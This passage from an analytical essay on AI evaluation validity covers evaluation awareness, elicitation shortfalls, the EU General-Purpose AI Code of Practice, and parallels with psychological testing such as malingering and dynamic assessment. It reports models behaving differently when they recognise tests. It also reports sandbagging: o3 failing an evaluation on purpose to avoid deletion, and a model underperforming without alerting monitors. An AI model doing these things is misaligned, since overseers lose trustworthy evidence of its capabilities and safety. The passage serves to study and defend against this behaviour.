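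Later work supports the criticism but does not rule out an internal signal. When Nayan and colleagues asked 32 open models to classify prompts from Devbunova's dataset, the best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. But on another set of questions, rewording reduced one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probe detected something inside the model that the rewording did not change, though this may have been the questions' subject matter.

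Donnelly and colleagues' model printed a symbol that they could check their probes against. One probe scored 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark, but every prompt in that benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The same probe did no better than chance on the three other datasets, so it may have been responding to a simple cue such as the opening word.

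The threat to validity remains whichever side is right about the probes. If a model behaves more cautiously when a prompt looks like an exam, its test results will be misleading even if it has no general idea of what a test is. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because if the model responds only to layout, evaluators need only change the layout.

### Old and new ways to disguise a test

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses three remedies: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn in training about tests, and suppressing models' recognition that they are being tested.

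Making tests realistic is an attempt at what social scientists call an unobtrusive measure, one that people do not notice. For instance, a museum can learn which exhibit is most popular from the wear on the floor in front of it. OpenAI came close to such a measure by taking 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models and having Astra redo the last turn of each, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Yet evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs and only 0.76% of the original ones. This comparison is imperfect because a mixture of other models produced the originals.

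Replaying real work suits tests of propensity better than tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's staff presumably do not ask for help with weapons, and evaluators cannot wait to see what attackers achieve. Evaluators could partly make up for this by comparing a model's test score with its performance at legitimate work that needs the same skills. If a model finds flaws in customers' code far more often than comparable flaws in a hacking test, the evaluators should doubt the test.

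Another classic remedy is to hide the purpose of a study from participants who know they are in one. This is hard with models, partly because their information about the world is out of date. Hobbhahn describes a test that depended on o4-mini believing that a successor model existed. The model would not accept that there was an o4 or o5, and Apollo had to change the setup. A more realistic test can therefore be less convincing to a model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the surrounding scenario was realistic. Capability tests are especially hard to disguise because they need difficult tasks with answers that someone can check.

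The simplest way to disguise a test is to tell the model, falsely, that it is not being tested. When Donnelly and colleagues did this, the share of MMLU questions on which their model printed the symbol fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. The model may still have recognized the exam but applied the printing rule to the statement in the prompt. A model that had learned that evaluators lie might ignore such a statement.

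Limiting a model's exposure to test material in training is like recruiting participants who have never taken a psychology course. Developers have more control over what a model reads than anyone has over what a person reads. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer even when they never mentioned a test. But removing test material may not be enough. Apollo and OpenAI removed examples of test-aware reasoning before one round of training, and the rate of such reasoning still went up. In a longer run of reinforcement learning, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reinforcement learning consists of graded tasks, so a model may learn to reason about its grader from the training itself, without having read anything about evaluations.

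To suppress a model's recognition of a test, researchers find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies recognition and weaken it while the model answers. Research on people has no real equivalent. Hobbhahn recounts that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognition had been improving its behavior. Donnelly and colleagues found that the method worked worst on an exam, MMLU, where it reduced the rate of the symbol only from 99.7% to 90.6%, compared with a reduction from 5.0% to 0.2% on HarmBench. Suppressing only the model's mentions of tests is not enough either. In Montoya, Haskins and Adams's *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, two models trained to write code differently in tests continued to do so after researchers removed every detected mention of a test from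 their reasoning.

The intervention can also damage the model. When Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, changed internal activity along a similar direction, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some strengths. On a capability test, a higher score after suppression would be good evidence that the model had been holding back, but an unchanged or lower score would be ambiguous, because the suppression might have failed or might have harmed the model's abilities. Fine-tuning doesn't require convincing the model that the test is real, and it has recovered concealed skills in models built to hide them.

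### A threat that changes form

Reactive arrangements are harder to counter when the subject is a model. People also recognise experiments, guess their purpose and sometimes fail tests deliberately, as malingerers do. Researchers usually disguise the test, but this works less well on models that have trained on many graded tasks and whose training data may include published descriptions of the tests they face.

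Adding more subjects also helps less with models than with people. In a sample of people, some usually suspect the purpose of a study and others don't, so a researcher can interview them afterwards and compare the two groups. A thousand runs of one model share the same training, so none is naive in the way a new participant is. Evaluators can still compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't, as OpenAI did in its simulation of staff coding tasks. Where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% in the full set. Recognition that Astra wrote down is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but unstated recognition still could.

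None of these threats seems to be specific to models. The closest to an exception is that the developer who sets the test has also trained the model on similar tests, but schools that coach pupils for their own examinations do much the same. The ability to change whether a subject recognises a test by altering its internals does seem to be new, but that is a remedy rather than a threat to validity.

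The type of validity threatened depends on the claim. If a model behaves well in a test but badly in use, the problem is external validity. If a model sandbags, the score measures its willingness instead of its ability, which is a problem of construct validity. Repeating the test in a different setting will not correct this if the model sandbags there too.

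## Internal and external validity in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. A companion document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, details how to do this in three parts. One of them, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

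### A voluntary code for a binding law

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that a company can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not a signatory.

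The obligations had applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office started enforcing them on schedule a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

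The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of the most advanced models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request for information is not a ruling that an evaluation lacked validity.

### New meanings for old terms

In the Code, an evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and it has no methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. For Campbell and Stanley, internal validity meant that the treatment caused the observed difference. The Code's definition doesn't mention a treatment, which suits dangerous-capability tests because most of them don't have one.

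The Code's treatment of internal validity suits uplift trials less well. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists such trials among the Code's methods as "human enhancement studies". Even if a trial measures everyone's performance accurately, researchers can mistake a difference that existed between the groups beforehand for an effect of the model. The Code's examples of good practice include controlling for confounding variables but not random assignment.

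The Code's concept of external validity is closer to Campbell and Stanley's. It means that results can be used as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting the test environment, its differences from the real world, and its diversity. Documenting a difference helps readers, but it does not show how much the difference matters. For example, AISI disclosed that nobody was defending its hardest simulated network, but this could not show how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform against a security team.

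These definitions probably come from *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research institute RAND. The paper proposed that evaluations should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. Portability means that different institutions can easily run the same test on their own systems. The paper listed the chairs of the Code's working groups among its main intended readers.

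About a month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed the same four qualities in the same order. Both documents define internal validity as results that "represent the truth in the evaluation setting", and they define external validity almost identically. The RAND paper cites earlier work for its definition of internal validity, so the drafters could have used a common source, but the close match makes it more likely that they used the paper itself.

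The table shows how the three texts classify five matters. The last column uses the four types of validity from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002).

| Matter | RAND paper | Second draft | Final Code | Four validities of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size and statistical power | Internal | Internal | Internal | Statistical conclusion |
| Test material in the training data | Internal | Internal | Internal | Construct |
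| A model's evasion of oversight | Not listed | Elicitation | Internal and elicitation | Construct or external, depending on the claim |
| Elicitation | External | External, with its own measure | Separate appendix | Construct |
| Resemblance to real conditions | External | External | External | External |

The Code's glossary has no entry for construct validity, which the RAND paper had treated as part of external validity. In the final Code, internal validity covers much of what falls under statistical conclusion validity or construct validity in the 2002 scheme.

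This matters because the Code doesn't require developers to deal with every problem on the list. It introduces its examples with "e.g.", and under its glossary only lists introduced by "including" set a required minimum. A developer could therefore argue that a large sample and blind grading are enough to show internal validity, without addressing contamination, even though extra runs reduce sampling error without correcting for leaked answers.

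The final text is also weaker on contamination than the draft. The European Commission's second draft suggested that developers keep test data out of training and provide evidence that contamination was absent. The final version drops the suggestion about evidence. It mentions canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that test authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training. A developer can exclude every file with a canary string and still train on a web page where someone has copied the answers without the string.

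The internal validity list also includes techniques that measure or reduce a model's capability to evade oversight. Measuring this capability makes sense because a model that evades oversight can distort its own evaluation results. Reducing it is riskier because the Code elsewhere lists the same capability as a source of systemic risk. If an evaluator reduces it only for the test, the tested model is safer than the one released to the public.

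The second draft also proposed numerical targets, such as having 75% of the evaluations in a developer's report show high internal and external validity. The final appendix on rigor applies the requirement to all the evaluations it covers and gives no percentages. Dropping the percentages made little difference, because calculating the share of valid evaluations requires first deciding whether each one is valid.

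### Elicitation gets its own appendix

Paskov and colleagues regarded strong elicitation as a way to achieve external validity. One of their examples was Meta's testing of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards by fine-tuning. The test therefore provided little evidence about the risks of a model that anyone could download and alter.

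The final Code covers elicitation in Appendix 3.2, separately from internal and external validity. This is an improvement, because an evaluation can meet the Code's definitions of both and still miss most of a model's ability. For example, if AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview a hundred times on The Last Ones with too small a token budget and published its evaluation code, the sample would be large and the result reproducible, but the model would presumably never succeed.

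Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimize the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test, including sandbagging. The Code's examples include fine-tuning the model, rewriting prompts, and changing the computing budget, scaffold or tools.

Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios, meaning the people who might use the model to do harm. They must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use. A company that plans to sell a model inside a coding agent, for instance, has to test it with an equivalent scaffold and tools. This second duty also covers uses of similar models that the company knows about and cannot rule out for its own. It is easier to check than the first, since a company knows its own plans.

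Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including support for finding software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Teams should also have access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the evaluation, debugging it, running it and analyzing the results, so only part of it is left for elicitation.

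Twenty business days is enough for only some methods. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest network took a median of 42.6 hours, so twelve runs of that length would take about 21 days one after another, or less than two days in parallel. An eight-week laboratory trial would take too long. The Code allows for this by making the time depend on the risk, the method and how new the method is.

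During development, companies can run lighter evaluations that need not meet Appendix 3, but they must complete the full process before putting a model on the market.

### Matching the attacker

The duty to match misuse actors sets the budget in the formula for elicitation shortfall. Evaluators have to elicit capabilities only as well as a particular kind of attacker would, which limits an otherwise open-ended search, at least for misuse.

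The Code does not define the attacker, however. Each developer writes its own risk scenarios, so a developer that assumes a lone amateur has less elicitation ability to match than one that assumes a well-funded group. The Code is much more specific about people who might try to steal a model. Its definition of "non-state external threats" describes about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The drafters could have written a similar definition for the people whose elicitation abilities developers must match.

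It is also unclear whether evaluators should match one attacker or all of them. Suppose each attacker independently has a 2% chance of finding a much better way to use the model. An evaluation team that matches one attacker also has a 2% chance, but the chance that at least one of 100 attackers finds such a method is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If that attacker shares it, the others no longer need skill at elicitation. The attackers also have more time than the evaluators, and they can use methods that researchers publish after the test.

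The Code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin. According to the Future of Life Institute, the margin must account for under-elicitation, but the Code does not fix its size. GPT-4 Turbo's shortfall on one kind of software flaw was at least 66 percentage points, and few developers would choose a margin that large unless required to.

The Code names loss of control as one of its four specified risks. The duty to match attackers does not apply when a model might escape human control by itself, because there is no human attacker to match. Developers must still match the expected use and minimize under-elicitation, but "minimize" does not specify how much effort is enough.

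"State of the art" does not set one either. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers accept as best practice. The second draft had two more concrete tests. It assumed that elicitation was state of the art when the techniques matched the best-known combination for that model or comparable ones. For the most severe risks, it also required developers to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading research projects outside safety, which an inspector could have checked by comparing staff time and computing budgets. Appendix 3.2 of the final Code contains neither test.

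It is easier to show that a developer has failed the remaining standard than to show that it has met it. If a developer states the attacker's skills and budget, the AI Office could give an outside team the same resources and see whether it gets a much higher score. A much higher score would be strong evidence that the developer had not matched the attacker. A similar score would be weaker evidence in the developer's favor, since both teams might have missed the same method. An inspector could also ask the developer to test its elicitation methods on a model with a hidden ability of known size.

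Checks like these require staff, and according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit. Outside evaluators could do some of the work, and the Code generally requires developers to use them unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code also forbids developers from storing or analyzing the evaluators' test questions without permission, which reduces the risk of contamination.

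The AI Office is still working out how much access outside evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who would work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's.

### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It recorded "Not Mentioned" for five of the models (Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max). xAI, which developed Grok-4, signed the Code's safety chapter.

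The other three developers disclosed different details. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts at long virology questions, and prompts that it revised after studying failures. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported up to twelve attempts at hacking exercises. It also used scaffolds and versions of the model trained not to refuse, but did not specify which tests used each technique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests. Its tests of AI research used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in both cases.

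These details show effort, but none of the entries identifies an attacker whose abilities the developer tried to match. OpenAI had identified one a few months earlier in its study of gpt-oss. OpenAI also published its 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on request without alerting monitors, which is directly relevant to the Code's duty to minimize deception.

Public silence does not prove a breach of the Code, because signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive details from the summaries. The 2025 comparison also predates enforcement, but it shows that outsiders could not judge how hard most of these developers had tried.

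*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would give outsiders more information. Under its three items on elicitation, a report should identify the exact version of the model, state which safeguards were active and how the evaluators adapted to them, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. Where publishing the details would help attackers, the standard recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

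STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer can meet it by honestly describing a poor attempt. Some of its other items, which call for the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative test conditions, reveal more about a shortfall. For example, if a report gives scores at several token budgets, readers can see whether the score was still rising when the evaluators stopped, which even a detailed description of a single setup cannot show.

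When a report compares the model with people, STREAM also calls for it to describe how the evaluators elicited the people's performance. Experts, too, may underperform when they are tired, poorly paid or short of time, so a model that outscores them in the test may not outscore them at their best.

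## Whether people and animals show the same shortfall

Elicitation shortfalls occur in people as well as in language models, which provide striking examples. Campbell and Stanley's list of threats has no entry for such shortfalls, but psychologists who test job applicants, schoolchildren, patients and infants have known for decades that a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the ability is missing. Some of their remedies closely resemble the methods that AI evaluators use now.

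### What people can do and what they do

In 1949 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided tests into two kinds. Tests of maximum performance, such as intelligence tests, measure how well people do at their best. Tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires, measure what people usually do. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes his 1960 description of typical-performance tests as investigating "not what the person can do but what he does". By this division, a dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of maximum performance and a propensity evaluation is one of typical performance.

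Maximum performance depends on effort. In 1988 Paul Sackett and two colleagues set out the conditions that produce it at work: people know they are being evaluated, they are told to try very hard, and the evaluation is short enough for them to stay focused. If everyone makes a full effort, differences in score should mainly reflect ability. Klehe and Latham tested this with 167 business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted how well the students ordinarily worked with others, but only ability predicted how well they did over five days under maximum-performance conditions. The conditions seem to have evened out motivation, though only 79 of the students had supplied data on it. Two laboratory experiments found that such conditions also raise scores, but another found no increase.

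Each of Sackett's conditions can fail with a model. Awareness of being evaluated may not bring out full effort. OpenAI's o3 failed an evaluation on purpose after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted. An instruction to try hard may not be the best prompt for drawing out a model's abilities. A short session suits people, whose attention fades, but Claude Mythos Preview was still getting further into a simulated network as it approached 100 million tokens.

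Psychologists also know that a time limit can hide ability. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) distinguishes speeded tests, on which everyone would score perfectly given enough time, from power tests, on which everyone has enough time and only knowledge or skill limits the score. Most tests mix the two, and one rule of thumb is that 90% of test-takers should finish 90% of the questions. An evaluator who sets a low token budget and concludes that a model lacks a skill has treated a speeded test as a power test. AISI's search for minimum informative budgets has much the same purpose as the rule of thumb.

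### What a child can do with help

A child who cannot solve a problem alone may solve it after a hint. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the distance between these two levels the zone of proximal development, and dynamic assessment is a family of methods for measuring it. In the version that *Gifted and Average-Ability Children’s Potential for Solving Analogy Items* describes, an examiner tests the child, trains the child, and then tests again. The quantity of interest is a difference between two scores:

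zone of proximal development = performance with help − performance alone

An elicitation shortfall is the same kind of difference, between the best score within reach and the score the evaluators obtained.

*Fine-Grained Assessment of Children's Text Comprehension Skills* distinguishes two approaches to dynamic assessment. In the interactionist approach, a teacher adapts the help to each child and tries to reach the child's maximum. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt and scaffold until the score stops rising does something similar. In the interventionist approach, the examiner arranges the help in advance and measures how much of it a child needs to reach a set level. This resembles Donoway and colleagues' measure of how much information training must supply before a model performs well.

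Interventionist assessment makes children easier to compare because they all go through the same procedure. Evaluators comparing two models must also choose between using a fixed procedure and searching for the best procedure for each model. Psychologists have not solved this problem either. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, a review, reports that dynamic testing is hard to standardize, especially the feedback and teaching. It describes some evidence that the results predict later outcomes, but less evidence about the consequences of using them.

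The comparison between children and models is imperfect in two ways. First, evaluators can restore a saved model to its state before the hint, but examiners cannot do this with a child, so some of the child's improvement may come from taking the test twice. Second, examiners who use dynamic assessment want to know how well a child learns, so they don't mind if the help teaches something new, whereas evaluators sometimes need to know whether training revealed an ability or taught it.

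### Scores below chance

Some people have a reason to score badly, such as a patient who seeks compensation for a faked memory loss. Psychologists call such faking malingering, and since the 1970s clinicians have caught some malingerers with forced-choice tests. For example, the patient sees a number and later has to pick it out from a pair. A patient who doesn't remember the numbers will guess and get about half right, so one who gets far fewer right probably recognized the numbers and avoided them.

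On 50 two-choice items, the probability that a guesser gets 17 or fewer right is

P(17 or fewer) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 17)] / 2^50 ≈ 0.016

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 50. Guessing produces a score this low only about 1.6% of the time, so the score suggests deliberate error. The probability that the patient is malingering is not therefore 98.4%, because it also depends on how common malingering is. Clinicians combine the score with interviews and records.

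A score below chance is evidence that the patient has the ability, because nobody can reliably avoid right answers without knowing them. The same reasoning applies to a model that sandbags. On the 868 questions of the robust WMDP biology test, a model that guessed would get 217 right on average and 189 or fewer about 1.5% of the time.

This method reliably catches only malingerers who score far below chance. A patient who knows every answer but gets each one right with a probability of 40% has a 24% chance of scoring 17 or fewer. More items would make such a patient easy to catch. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm does not tire, so items are easy to add when the subject is a model. But adding items will not expose a subject who aims to get exactly half of them right. The password-locked models, for example, had the same scores as models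 that were genuinely weaker.

Clinicians also use other short tests of effort, and the Institute of Medicine says they sometimes scatter these among the main tests. Evaluators could mix in easy questions that look dangerous. If a model failed them but passed equally easy questions on harmless subjects, evaluators would have reason to be suspicious.

### Infants and a chimpanzee

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they do with it. Native speakers occasionally say "swimmed" although they know the right form. Psychologists who study infants and animals use the same distinction, because their subjects can't explain what went wrong.

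Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes an experiment that revealed an ability by measuring an easier response. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore measured where infants looked, which requires no hand control, during puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing beneath it. The infants looked longer at the floating object, and Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. The result shows only that infants can tell the two scenes apart, though surprise is the most likely explanation for the longer looks. Even so, where infants look is better evidence of what they know than whether they drop their toys.

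Giving a subject an easier way to respond does not always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it. Researchers therefore had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, grow up among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone says only that this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. That caution is justified, because Nim's failure shows only that the vocal tract was not the sole obstacle for one animal taught in one way. Similarly, if a model still fails with a better scaffold, this shows only that the old scaffold was not the sole cause of its failure.

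### Fair comparisons of people and machines

From cases like these, Firestone drew three rules for comparing people with machines, mainly programs that classify images.

The first rule is to give machines the same limits as humans. Changes that people cannot see may cause a classifier to mislabel a picture, which makes human and machine vision seem deeply different. When researchers looked for changes that would fool classifiers fitted with a model of the human retina, the altered pictures also fooled people who saw them only briefly.

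The second rule is to give humans the same limits as machines. Some classifiers label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than expected by chance.

The third rule is to fit the task to the subject. People suddenly become unable to recognize an object when they see too small a patch of the picture. A classifier's accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but researchers had selected those patches for people. The classifier's accuracy also dropped suddenly when researchers used patches selected for it.

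Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine classifiers stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone argues that unfair testing does not explain this result. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, a later response, says it is still unclear how many of the other differences between people and classifiers are real.

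Some tests have been unfair to language models too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss a study in which people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

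A dangerous-capability evaluation should aim to find the conditions under which the model does well, rather than to compare it fairly with humans. Fitting the task to the model serves that aim. Giving a machine human limits helps a psychologist who wants to know whether machines and humans work alike, but an attacker will not limit a model this way, and an evaluator who does will increase the shortfall.

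### Task demands since 2024

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (April 2024), Hu and Frank tested whether models resemble young children, whose performance suffers more than older children's from difficulties unrelated to the ability under test. These difficulties, which psychologists call task demands, include understanding the question and keeping several things in mind.

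Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in four areas and scored each area with a more demanding and a less demanding method. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the less demanding method was to compare the probabilities it assigned to them. For two kinds of reasoning, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. For predicting the last word of a passage, the two methods were again asking the model and reading its probabilities.

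The less demanding method generally produced better results, and the advantage was largest in small models. Except in word prediction, they measured this gap in log odds:

gap = ln[*e* / (1 − *e*)] − ln[*d* / (1 − *d*)]

Here *e* is the share of right answers with the easier method and *d* the share with the more demanding one. Suppose a small model scores 60% and 40%, and a large one 95% and 90%. In percentage points the gap falls from 20 to 5, but in log odds it only falls from 0.81 to 0.75. So if the gap shrinks substantially in log odds, the cause is not just that large models are approaching 100%.

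The gap shrank significantly with size in three of the four areas. The exception was a set of trick problems, on which the larger models strongly preferred a tempting wrong answer. A model can therefore score below chance without getting answers wrong on purpose, so the clinicians' forced-choice method works only when the wrong options are no more attractive than the right ones.

Later research agrees with Hu and Frank about small models but not about which method is easier for large ones. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages. Across the largest instruction-tuned model in each of six families, accuracy averaged 78% from sentence probabilities and 70% from asking. Google's Gemma 4 31B did better when asked, scoring 82% compared with 76% from probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning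 in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that asking generally gave better results, on a different kind of language task.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) gave 17 models pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was emphasized, for example with capital letters. Small models did better when he compared the probabilities of the two sentences, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when he asked them to choose, and the best result was 95.3%. His explanation is that models seldom write emphasized words unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities is unreliable. When he replaced the emphasis with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write, accuracy fell more when he compared probabilities than when he asked the models to choose.

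An evaluator therefore cannot assume that one format is the least demanding for every model, and has to try several. Outside evaluators may not have that choice. Hu and Frank had to leave out models that companies offer only through their own servers, because those servers did not supply the probabilities. Newer models seem to have less difficulty following an answer format, but AISI found that low token limits hide more of what they can do, so evaluators cannot expect the shortfall to disappear as models improve.

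### The case for continuity

Every cause of an elicitation shortfall listed in the table has a counterpart in people or animals. Several of the pairs come from Millière and Rathkopf, who argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom ask whether something unrelated to the ability caused its failures.

| Cause of the low score | People and animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
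| The required response is too hard | Infants drop toys although they expect things to fall | A small model cannot say which sentence is correct but gives it a higher probability |
| Too little room to work | A student fails at mental arithmetic but succeeds with pen and paper | A model fails with a small token budget and succeeds with a larger one |
| Something else interferes | A bilingual child's other language gets in the way on a vocabulary test | Memorized answers get in the way of a general method that the model has learned |
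| The subject does not try | An animal recognizes itself in a mirror but does not bother to remove a mark | A model gives up because it wrongly decides that the task is impossible |
| The subject fails on purpose | A patient feigns memory loss | A model sandbags |

Changes of wording also affect both, as pollsters know from surveys.

The best objection to this argument is that people who test humans know far more about their subjects than evaluators know about models. An examiner can guess that a pupil is nervous or has misread the question, because the examiner has been a pupil. Evaluators have never been models, so they may overlook difficulties they don't share. Millière and Rathkopf mention a dispute about why models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was rearranged. Some researchers concluded that the models could not reason by analogy, and others replied that the models could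 not count letters reliably, which people do without noticing. Testers can also overlook the difficulties of infants, and more so those of chimpanzees, so this looks like a difference of degree.

### The case for difference

Models differ from people and animals partly in what others can do with them before and after a test. The evaluator can retrain a model and run identical copies of it in parallel. An attacker who gains control of the model can work on it for longer than the evaluator did, and with later tools.

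Retraining has a clear precedent in dynamic assessment, where training is part of the test. Evaluators have much more control than teachers, though the difference is only one of degree. They can remove a model's refusals, undo the training, and try a hundred other kinds of training from the same starting point. Having more procedures to search gives them more chances to miss the best one, but they also have remedies that no examiner has.

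Identical copies of a model matter because many attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. No one can copy a candidate who failed an exam, but an attacker could hire fifty people of similar skill, who might do better than fifty copies because copies share the same blind spots. Copies also help the evaluator, who can test fifty procedures at once without wondering whether the subjects differ. In this respect too, models differ from people in degree.

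Human testing has no easy parallel to an attacker who can use the same model that evaluators tested. A candidate who fails a test may succeed years later with a better coach, but nobody can tell whether the test missed an ability or the candidate has since acquired it. A stored model does not change over time, which rules out maturation as an explanation and lets a later team show how much an earlier one missed. When the Project Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without retraining, for example, the first test must have missed what the model could already do.

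The shortfall can therefore grow after the test is over. The evaluators' score is fixed, but the best score that anyone could get from the model on a given budget can rise over time, because researchers publish new methods and computing tends to get cheaper. The evaluators' score might be 10 points below what the best methods could achieve in the year of the test and 40 points below what the best methods could achieve two years later, even though the model hasn't changed.

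Designers of locks and ciphers have long faced this problem, because an attacker can study the same design for decades with improving tools. The closest case with human subjects may be drug testing in sport, where laboratories store athletes' samples and test them again years later with better methods. Unlike a stored sample, however, a stored model can still carry out an attack. The causes of the low score are familiar from people and animals, but when a model's weights are public or stolen, there seems to be a difference in kind in how long the tested subject remains available, and to whom.

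The difference is much smaller for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve and withdraw the model if its score becomes too high, much as an employer can reassess an employee.
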